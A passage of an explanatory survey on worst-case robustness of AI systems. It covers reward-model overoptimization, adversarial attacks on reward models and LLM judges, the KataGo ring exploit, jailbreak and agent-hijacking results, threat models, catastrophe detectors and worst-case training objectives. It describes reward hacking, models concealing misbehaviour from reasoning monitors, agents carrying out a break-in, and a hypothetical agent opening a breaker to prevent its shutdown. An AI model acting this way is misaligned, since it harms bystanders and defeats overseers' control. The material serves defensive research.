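With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise it from about 5 to about 12. This assumes that each new judge starts out as good as the first one did. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models and a gold model in place of people. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below the starting model's in the first round but stayed above it after four rounds. The gains faded after the third round, and none of the methods they tried eliminated overoptimization entirely.

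Wolf and colleagues got clearly better results when they trained each new judge on all the labels so far rather than only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original state in every round was also safer. When they continued from the latest version instead, a model that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better judge.

Fresh labels help only if people can recognize the exploit and respond before training has made much use of it. FAR.AI doubts developers can count on people to do either. A model may find new errors faster than people can label them, or learn to fool people too. Those who are less worried reply that if people can keep correcting the judge, its weaknesses mainly determine how many labels training needs.

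### Adversarial training of reward models

Instead of waiting for the language model to find an exploit, a developer can search for exploits in advance and train the judge on them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this without asking people to label the results. They trained a language model as an adversary and rewarded it according to the scores r₁ from the target judge and r₂ from a second reward model:

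r₁ − λ·r₂, provided that r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers

The weight λ was between 8 and 12. Both reward models should score a good answer highly, so the adversary does best with answers that only the target scores highly. The researchers paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new judge on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked.

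The attack worked well on leading reward models that lacked this training. Human raters confirmed that it had fooled Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model in every case they checked, and two larger NVIDIA models in 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

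With the adversarially trained judge, RLHF kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as usual. The model's best result was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that hacking began later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final model worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

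The method cannot find answers that both reward models overrate, and ensembles also fail on these answers. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. FAR.AI cites image classifiers that learned through adversarial training to resist the attacks used on them, but still failed on adversarial examples made for a different model. A developer should therefore test the new judge with a kind of attack that was not used in its training.

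### Testing current judges

A judge can do well on a standard benchmark and still respond to the wrong features of a text. *reWordBench* (2025) tests for this by rewording a benchmark's questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), there are 28 such changes, including paraphrasing and converting text to speech and back. Leading reward models became much less accurate on the changed text, and some did significantly worse than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of chat questions, and also helped with other kinds of change.

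Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models, including one that ranked first on a major benchmark, can score gibberish above answers written by GPT-5.

Developers also use general language models as judges, by asking them whether an answer is correct. These judges can be just as easy to fool. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites research where trivial inputs led them to accept wrong answers up to 80–90% of the time. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the problem persists even when the judge uses more advanced reasoning techniques, but adding examples of such inputs to the judge's training data greatly reduces it.

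These tests show that exploits exist. Whether training will find them depends on the starting model and how much training is allowed to change it. If a language model almost never writes gibberish, training may not reinforce it, even if the judge would score it highly. But a model that sometimes writes lists will soon write more of them if the judge favors lists. Developers should therefore give the most weight to the judge's errors on text that the model already produces.

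Reward hacking also happens when the scorer is an ordinary program, as in the OpenAI training run described earlier. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents trying to satisfy a scorer can harm people who have nothing to do with the task, although it does not establish that rewards for hacking in training caused the attack.

Penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it reward hacking makes the monitor another judge for training to exploit. Großmann cites research from 2025 which found that training against monitors that read a model's reasoning can encourage the model to conceal misbehaviour. It is safer to use the monitor's findings to repair the faulty scorer and to keep the monitor out of the reward.

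## Whether more capable systems become more robust

If AI systems became more robust as they became more capable, developers could rely on general progress to make them reliable in the worst case. Before doing so, they would need evidence that more capable systems fail less often even when attackers adapt to each new system and have more computing power. Better resistance to a fixed set of old attacks would not be enough.

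### The attacks on KataGo

Go programs are a good test because they play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had faced an opponent throughout its training, by playing against itself, and because it searches through possible continuations before it moves. The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

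The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. The first adversary needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. These are its results against the original KataGo, where a "visit" is one step of search:

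| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Although the last two win rates come from only 50 games each, more search clearly reduces the weakness without eliminating it.

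The adversary loses even to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo misjudges a whole type of shape, so people can learn to exploit the weakness without following an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

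The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat either program. Other people have since used the ring strategy against several more of the leading programs.

### Later attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

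Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. All the adversaries in this table relied on rings:

| Defence | Defender's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions (May 2024 KataGo) | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 visits | 42% |
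| A different network architecture | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Training from known positions also failed to protect KataGo from a new attack. One adversary got the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but a final adversary trained with 26% as much compute as KataGo still beat it. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Adversarial training had therefore increased the compute needed for a successful attack, especially against a defender that searches more.

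For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness.

Novices can quickly learn to defend against rings, but the programs did not generalize well from one kind of ring to another. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding new attacks was a bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as the defensive training in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but these results show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee robustness.

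### The accuracy–robustness trade-off

In Go, nothing prevents a program from being both strong and robust. In other tasks the two goals can conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

Suppose a classifier has to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1, from one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

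Now suppose an adversary can shift each feature by 2η, or 0.06. This is tiny compared with the natural variation in a weak feature, but it is enough to make the average point to the wrong label. The theorem states that a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

When the strong feature is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. To reach 99%, it has to follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where they contradict the strong one. The adversary can create the same contradiction when the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then usually be wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the tradeoff between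 accuracy and robustness is part of the task.

Real image classifiers also lose accuracy on unaltered images when they are adversarially trained. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture. Where an exact match was available, the average loss was 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack. These classifiers all date from 2024 or earlier.

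Training on a much larger scale reduces the accuracy on ordinary images that a model loses when it is made robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a model trained on about 5 billion examples. The model scored 71% under attack and 83.9% on ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard test set. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison scored 91%.

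The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy persists in recent work, although better methods reduce it. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests two models that identify a location from a photograph. Standard adversarial training made neither model more robust without lowering its ordinary accuracy by at least 5 points. With a new method, the models reached 47% and 55% accuracy under attack while losing less than 5 points of ordinary accuracy.

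However, adversarial training does not always make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that it usually maintained or improved a text classifier's accuracy on those inputs. Tsipras and colleagues also found that it improved accuracy when training data was scarce.

### How to read a robustness scaling curve

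A scaling curve shows how performance changes as a model or its training grows, usually on logarithmic axes. A developer can plot failures under attack next to ordinary errors to see whether both fall at the same rate. If making a model ten times larger cuts its ordinary errors to a quarter, for example, the developer can check whether failures under attack fall as much.

- If failures under attack fall to a tenth, the robustness curve is steeper than the capability curve, and scale is helping to solve the problem.
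- If they also fall to a quarter, the curves are parallel and robustness is keeping pace.
- If they only halve, the robustness curve is shallower. The model is safer than before, but people may trust it with more dangerous work faster than its worst-case failures decline.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the failure rate of vision models fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. However, most of the image changes it tested were fixed in advance rather than adapted to each model, so the result is weak evidence that larger models better resist adaptive attacks.

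Robustness gains from scaling can also level off. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, would take about 10³⁰ operations with the methods of the time, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Accuracy on attacked images would then level off near 90%, partly because the attacks alter about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fits.

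*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) instead measures the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, modelled as a·Nᵅ for a model of size N. A smaller α is better. Effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1, but safety takes up a growing share of the budget if α is above 1. When a developer has to control several risks, the one with the largest α eventually accounts for most of the total effort, so results from small models can understate the problem.

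### Model size, adversarial training and attacker compute

Howe and colleagues studied language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly by training them as classifiers. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest model succeeded less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, however, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to attack.

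Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the input to slightly earlier. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning.

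Canale reanalysed the spam results and found that the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much defensive compute, which is a smaller share of its training budget. The estimate is uncertain because the smaller models went through more rounds of training, and it assumes that the attacker's effort per input stays the same.

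When attacker and defender both increase their effort, the attacker gains faster. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack. This extrapolates from classifiers much smaller than today's leading models.

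The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared versions of the chatbot Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For an attack that uses the model's internal calculations, the compute needed for a 50% success rate rose 20-fold, but most of that increase arose because the larger model takes about 14 times as much compute to run. For a low-compute attack that uses ready-made prompts, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model.

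Recent models show no steady improvement in robustness. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates for three Anthropic models of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of them. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested agents built on ten current models by disturbing their interactions. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others, but the overall link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. Two models with nearly equal capability differed more than tenfold in robustness on one benchmark. Larger reward models are not always more robust either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a reward model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than versions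 with 1 billion and 8 billion.

The best evidence for the optimistic view involves wrongly labelled examples, a milder kind of interference than an adversarial attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models on prompts that contained such examples. Among the models that could do the task, those with more capacity tended to tolerate more wrong labels.

Even if more capable models failed at the same rate, each failure could be more serious. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

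### Longer reasoning

Many language models can reason for longer before they answer, which improves their ordinary performance. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this also made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust without adversarial training. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions inserted in the prompt, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to get o1-preview to break its rules at the lowest reasoning setting, and 22.6 at the highest.

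Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could reword a harmful request until it was no longer clear that answering would break the rules. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of inserted instructions with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 75% with a limit of 16,000, while Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

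Reasoning can help a model respond safely when it has to infer a request's harmful aim from information scattered through a long text. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), raising an open model's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its rate of safe responses from 27.0% to 64.6%. High effort increased the rate only to 80.4%, though it more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

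Longer reasoning can also create weaknesses. If attackers can read the reasoning, each extra step is another chance for it to contain a secret or harmful material. Wu and colleagues counted it as a failure when inserted instructions appeared in the reasoning, and by that measure the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues showed that an attacker can also try to make a model reason less. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), switching on reasoning made one model more likely to carry out an attacker's instructions in nearly every setting.

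Longer reasoning seems to work best alongside adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that among models that process both images and text, longer reasoning added the most robustness to those that were already robust. Less robust models benefited only when the attacks were weak enough to leave the inputs close to the models' training data.

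## Deciding which inputs and failures count

A system's worst case depends on the threat model, which specifies what inputs an adversary may use, what the adversary knows, and which outcomes count as failure. A developer who calls a system robust therefore has to say what it is robust against. The updated KataGo, for example, could resist the original ring-building adversary but not a retrained version of it.

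Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give four questions that a threat model should answer:

- **What is the attacker's goal?** Some attackers need a particular error, while others benefit from any error.
- **What does the attacker know?** An attacker may have the model's parameters and training data, or may only be able to query it, perhaps a limited number of times.
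- **Which inputs can the attacker supply?**
- **Who moves first, and does the game repeat?** A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. A defender who moves first has to withstand attacks designed later.

### Small changes to ordinary inputs

Most early research on defending against adversarial examples made the same assumption about inputs. The attacker receives an ordinary input x and may add a change δ of limited size:

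‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The inputs the attacker can reach this way form a norm ball of radius ε around x. The subscript p determines how to measure the size of δ. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any pixel, so the altered sloth photograph from earlier lies in a ball of radius 0.0078. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with p = 0 it is the number of pixels changed. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the classifier's loss L(x + δ, y), where y is the correct label. Researchers then report how often the classifier gets the altered inputs wrong.

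This threat model is convenient to study. A tiny change to an image can't turn a sloth into a car, so researchers know the correct label without having anyone relabel the image. They can find strong attacks by calculating which changes raise the model's loss fastest. Because the set of allowed changes has an exact boundary, they can sometimes even prove that none of those changes causes an error.

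Measuring robustness is still difficult, because an attack that misses the worst δ makes a classifier look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported. One warning sign is that a defence does better against attackers who have the model's parameters than against attackers who can only query it. Attackers with the parameters can also make queries, so their attacks should succeed at least as often.

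Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. Papers often justified the norm ball with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. But an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

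The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it usually counts as a large change because so many pixels get new values.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
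| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement |
| Anything at all | A mask used to unlock a stolen phone |

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

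An unrestricted adversarial example need not be a small change to an ordinary input. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define it as any image x for which

f(x) ≠ o(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's label and o(x) is the label a person would give. The definition covers only images that look realistic to people, which leaves out random noise. It includes every adversarial example in a norm ball, so a classifier that fails on small changes also fails under this broader threat model.

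Song and colleagues trained a model to draw handwritten digits, told it which digit to draw, and searched for drawings that a target classifier misread. One target came with a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 5.8% of the digits tested. The researchers collected 1,000 misread drawings of each digit and showed each drawing to five people. For 88.8% of the drawings, most of the five people saw the intended digit. The proof was still correct, because it covered only small changes to the test digits, not newly drawn ones.

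Semantic adversarial examples change an input in ways people would notice but preserve its meaning. The attacker might photograph an object from an unusual angle or paraphrase a sentence, as in the reworded benchmark that misled reward models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also counts real, unaltered photographs as semantic adversarial examples when they are chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

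Protection against one kind of attack may not help against another. A classifier that resists small changes to every pixel can still fail when someone rotates the image slightly. FAR.AI cites evidence that defending against some kinds of change can make a model more vulnerable to others. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no effective defence against unrestricted adversarial examples outside toy problems.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

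In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a classifier that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Telling the two apart is very easy for people. Attackers would get the classifier's code and parameters and could submit any image of a bird or a bicycle. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) suggest that attackers could use photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and generated images. A single confident mistake would defeat the classifier, and the first to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

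The organizers tried to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. A classifier could abstain on every attack, as long as it correctly labelled 80% of a private set of ordinary images. An attack counted only if all the human judges agreed on the right answer, which ruled out ambiguous pictures such as one of a bird riding a bicycle.

Under these rules, a classifier could win by abstaining on anything unusual. That would be fine for sorting photographs, but not for every system. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that blocking a system's output in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

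The organizers began with a warm-up of three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted images, and the other two made small changes to pixels. Entrants' classifiers could abstain on a fifth of the images, and their scores excluded those images. A standard classifier that Google Brain had trained for the task scored 98.8% on ordinary images, 49.5% on rotated and shifted ones, and 2.5% and 8.0% on the two pixel attacks. By January 2019, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Lehigh universities had reached at least 95% on every attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on everything.

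This success does not show that the classifier would have survived the full contest. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to be tailored to the three attacks and to fail against new ones, so they planned a second stage with live attackers. That stage apparently never began. The contest's GitHub page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still lists Qin and Uesato's entry as being verified and the full contest as in preparation. Good First Issue's listing for the project dates the last code change to September 2020.

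### Why alignment researchers remove the size limit

Christiano helped design the contest, and the unrestricted threat model suits the problems that alignment researchers worry about. Bad weather can produce a camera image unlike anything in the training data, users can type whatever they like, and training against a judge can push a language model towards answers unlike any that people rated.

Removing the limit on the size of changes to an input makes robustness much harder to measure, because people have to judge each new attack and there is no well-defined set of inputs to prove anything about. Tests with small changes are still useful as a quick first check, since a system that fails them can't be robust in the broader sense, but passing them is only weak evidence of that broader robustness.

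### What a catastrophe detector must do

In the contest, a failure is a wrong label. An agent can do harm in many more ways, so its developer needs a catastrophe detector to flag the behaviour that counts as failure. The Alignment Research Center requires that a detector have a reasonable chance of catching anything people would consider a catastrophe, and that it be possible to build a useful model that almost never sets it off. A detector that flags every action meets the first requirement but makes the model useless.

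People can reasonably disagree about which failures count as catastrophes. *Learning with catastrophes* counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as one, but the Alignment Research Center calls such a collision undesirable, not catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as its example of a catastrophe. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* offers a useful check on a definition of acceptable behaviour. Developers should be happy to use any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. If they can imagine such a model that they would not want to use, their definition is too loose.

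For a model more capable than its overseers, the Alignment Research Center suggests building the detector from a weaker AI system that developers trust. The weaker system would get more time to think and could question the stronger model, run experiments, and flag any part of a proposed action it didn't understand.

Such a detector could still miss a catastrophe that the stronger model had disguised. Even a small chance of catching disguised harm would help developers tell a deceptive model from an honest one. If the chance is zero and the model knows it, the model can do harm while appearing harmless.

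False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a deceptive model reveals its deception in one test in a billion, while an honest model triggers a false alarm in one test in a million. False alarms would outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, and developers could not tell the two models apart.

**Implausible situations.** Christiano's detector ignores disasters that the agent could not have been expected to prevent. Otherwise an adversary could show a self-driving car an empty road, place a pedestrian on it, and count the collision as the car's failure. The car could then avoid failure only by never moving. The threat model should still include situations that are rare but plausible. For example, an office assistant may rarely receive forged emails, but anyone can send one.

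The contest could discard ambiguous images, but a deployed system has to do something with every input. A developer can label behaviour as forbidden, allowed or unclear, and train the system to ask a person about unclear cases. The developer should also report unclear cases separately from clear failures, because if labellers disagree about one case in a thousand, a combined count can't show whether the system fails once in a million.

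### Malign and benign failures

Christiano narrows the problem further by separating malign failures from benign ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly in a situation it doesn't know how to handle, perhaps in a way that an outside attacker can exploit. For example, an agent might open the wrong breaker on a power grid because it misread a sensor. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but uses its abilities to pursue a goal that nobody intended, as when the agent opens a breaker to stop its operators from shutting it down.

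Benign failures can kill people too. Christiano compares them to human incompetence, which can be disastrous when the stakes are high but doesn't consistently push events against people's interests. He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, but that eliminating malign ones may be possible.

Avoiding malign failures demands much less of a model than avoiding every mistake, which would require knowing the right answer in every situation. The model only has to refrain from working against people, and it can do that even when it is confused. The Alignment Research Center adds that catastrophic actions are usually complex, so a model is very unlikely to take one by accident. A model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should therefore cause one far more often than an honest model would by accident.

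The distinction between incompetence and competent action against someone's interests blurs when a system searches hard for the best way to satisfy an imperfect goal. Christiano imagines a system that predicts what a person wants, then searches every possible strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may find a strategy that exploits the error and harms the person. Christiano hopes that training systems to be corrigible, rather than to find the best possible action, will make the distinction clearer, but calls this hope highly speculative.

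The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify because the agents misunderstood their scorer but carried out the break-in competently, for a purpose nobody intended.

A developer can't concentrate on malign failures if a simple mistake could be catastrophic. An agent can destroy years of records with one badly chosen command.

### A threat model for an agent that must never delete backups

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to free up space on its servers. "Never delete backups" is too vague, because the hospital routinely discards old backups and because an agent can destroy one without deleting it. A written threat model might look like this:

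| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Protected backups | Every backup on a list that the agent cannot edit |
| Failure | The agent makes a protected backup impossible to restore, whether directly or by getting a person or program to do it |
| Not a failure | The agent refuses a request, or a backup is lost to a fault it could not have detected |
| Inputs the adversary controls | All emails, support tickets, file names, web pages and messages from other agents |
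| Inputs the adversary does not control | The protected list, administrators' logins and the operating system's reports about files |
| Adversary's knowledge | A full copy of the agent, with unlimited attempts to attack it |
| Order of moves | The developer finishes the agent, then the adversary attacks; both repeat this after each update |
| Unclear cases | Count as failures if the agent could have avoided them by asking an administrator |
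| Minimum usefulness | The agent completes 95% of ordinary clean-up requests |

The developer can test these rules on particular cases. If an agent deletes a hospital's protected backup because it was labeled as a duplicate in a forged support ticket, the agent has failed. This is true whether the failure was malign or benign, because the hospital has lost its backup.

Suppose the agent changes how long the hospital keeps its backups from 90 days to one, and a scheduled program deletes most of them overnight. This is a failure too, but a detector that looked only for delete commands from the agent would miss it. A better detector would run the agent on a copy of the hospital's system, let the scheduled programs finish, and try to restore every protected backup.

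The agent might also ask an administrator to approve a deletion but describe the backup as a temporary file. That counts as a failure because the agent got a person to destroy the backup. If the description was accurate but confusing, people may disagree about who was at fault. Under the rule for unclear cases, this is also a failure, since the agent could have asked whether the administrator understood that the file was a backup.

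If a faulty disk makes a backup look like an empty folder, the agent is not to blame for deleting it. The hospital still needs protection against that fault, such as a second copy stored elsewhere.

As with the stop sign, an attacker may have an easier option than fooling the model. Someone who steals an administrator's password can delete the backups without involving the agent. Storage that blocks every deletion for a fixed period would protect existing backups from both the thief and the agent. The agent could still spoil future backups, for instance by changing which folders the backup program copies, so the developer would have to include damage to future backups in the definition of failure.

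## Choosing a worst-case training objective

A threat model specifies which inputs and outcomes matter, but training also needs an objective, a single number to minimize. Objectives differ in how much weight they give to rare cases, so two developers with the same data and threat model can end up with very different systems.

Suppose a developer has to choose between three policies for an agent. A dangerous situation arises with probability 0.0001, and all other situations are ordinary. Policy A has a loss of 0.01 in ordinary situations and 100 in the dangerous one. Policy B has losses of 0.02 and 0.6. Policy C declines every request and has a loss of 0.5 in every situation.

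| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.019999 | 0.9999 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 0.6 = 0.020058 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% of cases | (0.0099 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100) / 0.01 = 1.0099 | (0.0099 × 0.02 + 0.0001 × 0.6) / 0.01 = 0.0258 | 0.5 | B |
| Worst case | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | C |

### From the average to the worst case

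Ordinary training minimizes the expected loss, E[ℓ(θ, x)]. This objective takes the least compute, because a random sample of inputs is enough to estimate it. But A's expected loss is only 0.00006 lower than B's, and B would be better if the dangerous situation were just 0.6% more common than the developer thought, a difference too small for anyone to detect when estimating the probability of a rare event.

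Robust optimization needs no probabilities. The developer chooses an uncertainty set U, which contains every input the system should be able to handle, and minimizes the largest loss on any of them:

minimize over θ: max ℓ(θ, x) for x in U

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace the worst-case objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. For the decades of later work outside deep learning, they cite the 2009 book *Robust Optimization* by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski. The developer has to find the worst input, which may be very hard, and the objective then depends on that input alone. It therefore favors C over B because C is better by 0.1 in the dangerous situation, even though C is worse by 0.48 in every other.

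Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these two. It is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a standard formula for it in terms of rewards. For losses, the formula is

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

Here η is a threshold, and only losses above it add to the second term. For A, with α = 0.01, the best threshold is 0.01, which gives 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001 × 99.99 = 1.0099, as in the table. The developer has to choose α, but B is best for any α between about 0.012% and 99.4%, so the choice hardly matters in this example.

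CVaR is hard to estimate when the dangerous cases are rare. A random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing the dangerous situation. If it does, the estimated loss in the worst 1% would be 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, and the developer would choose A.

### Sets of distributions, groups and failure limits

In distributionally robust optimization, the developer is unsure how often each situation will arise, and minimizes the highest expected loss over a set 𝒬 of possible distributions:

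minimize over θ: max E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)] for Q in 𝒬

If the dangerous situation might be up to ten times as common as estimated, the worst expected losses are 0.110 for A, 0.021 for B and 0.5 for C, so the developer should choose B. Choosing this way gives up some average performance if the original estimate was right. It also makes the calculation harder, because training has to search for the worst distribution as well as the best model.

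The objectives in the table are all special cases of minimizing the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. For expected loss, the set contains only one distribution. Robust optimization allows any distribution over U, including one that puts all its weight on the worst input. CVaR allows every distribution in which no case is more than 1/α times as common as in the original distribution. With α = 1%, the dangerous situation can be 100 times as common, and the expected loss of A is then 1.0099.

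A developer who knows which kinds of input might cause trouble can divide the data into groups and minimize the expected loss of the worst one:

minimize over θ: max E[ℓ(θ, x) | x in group g] over all groups g

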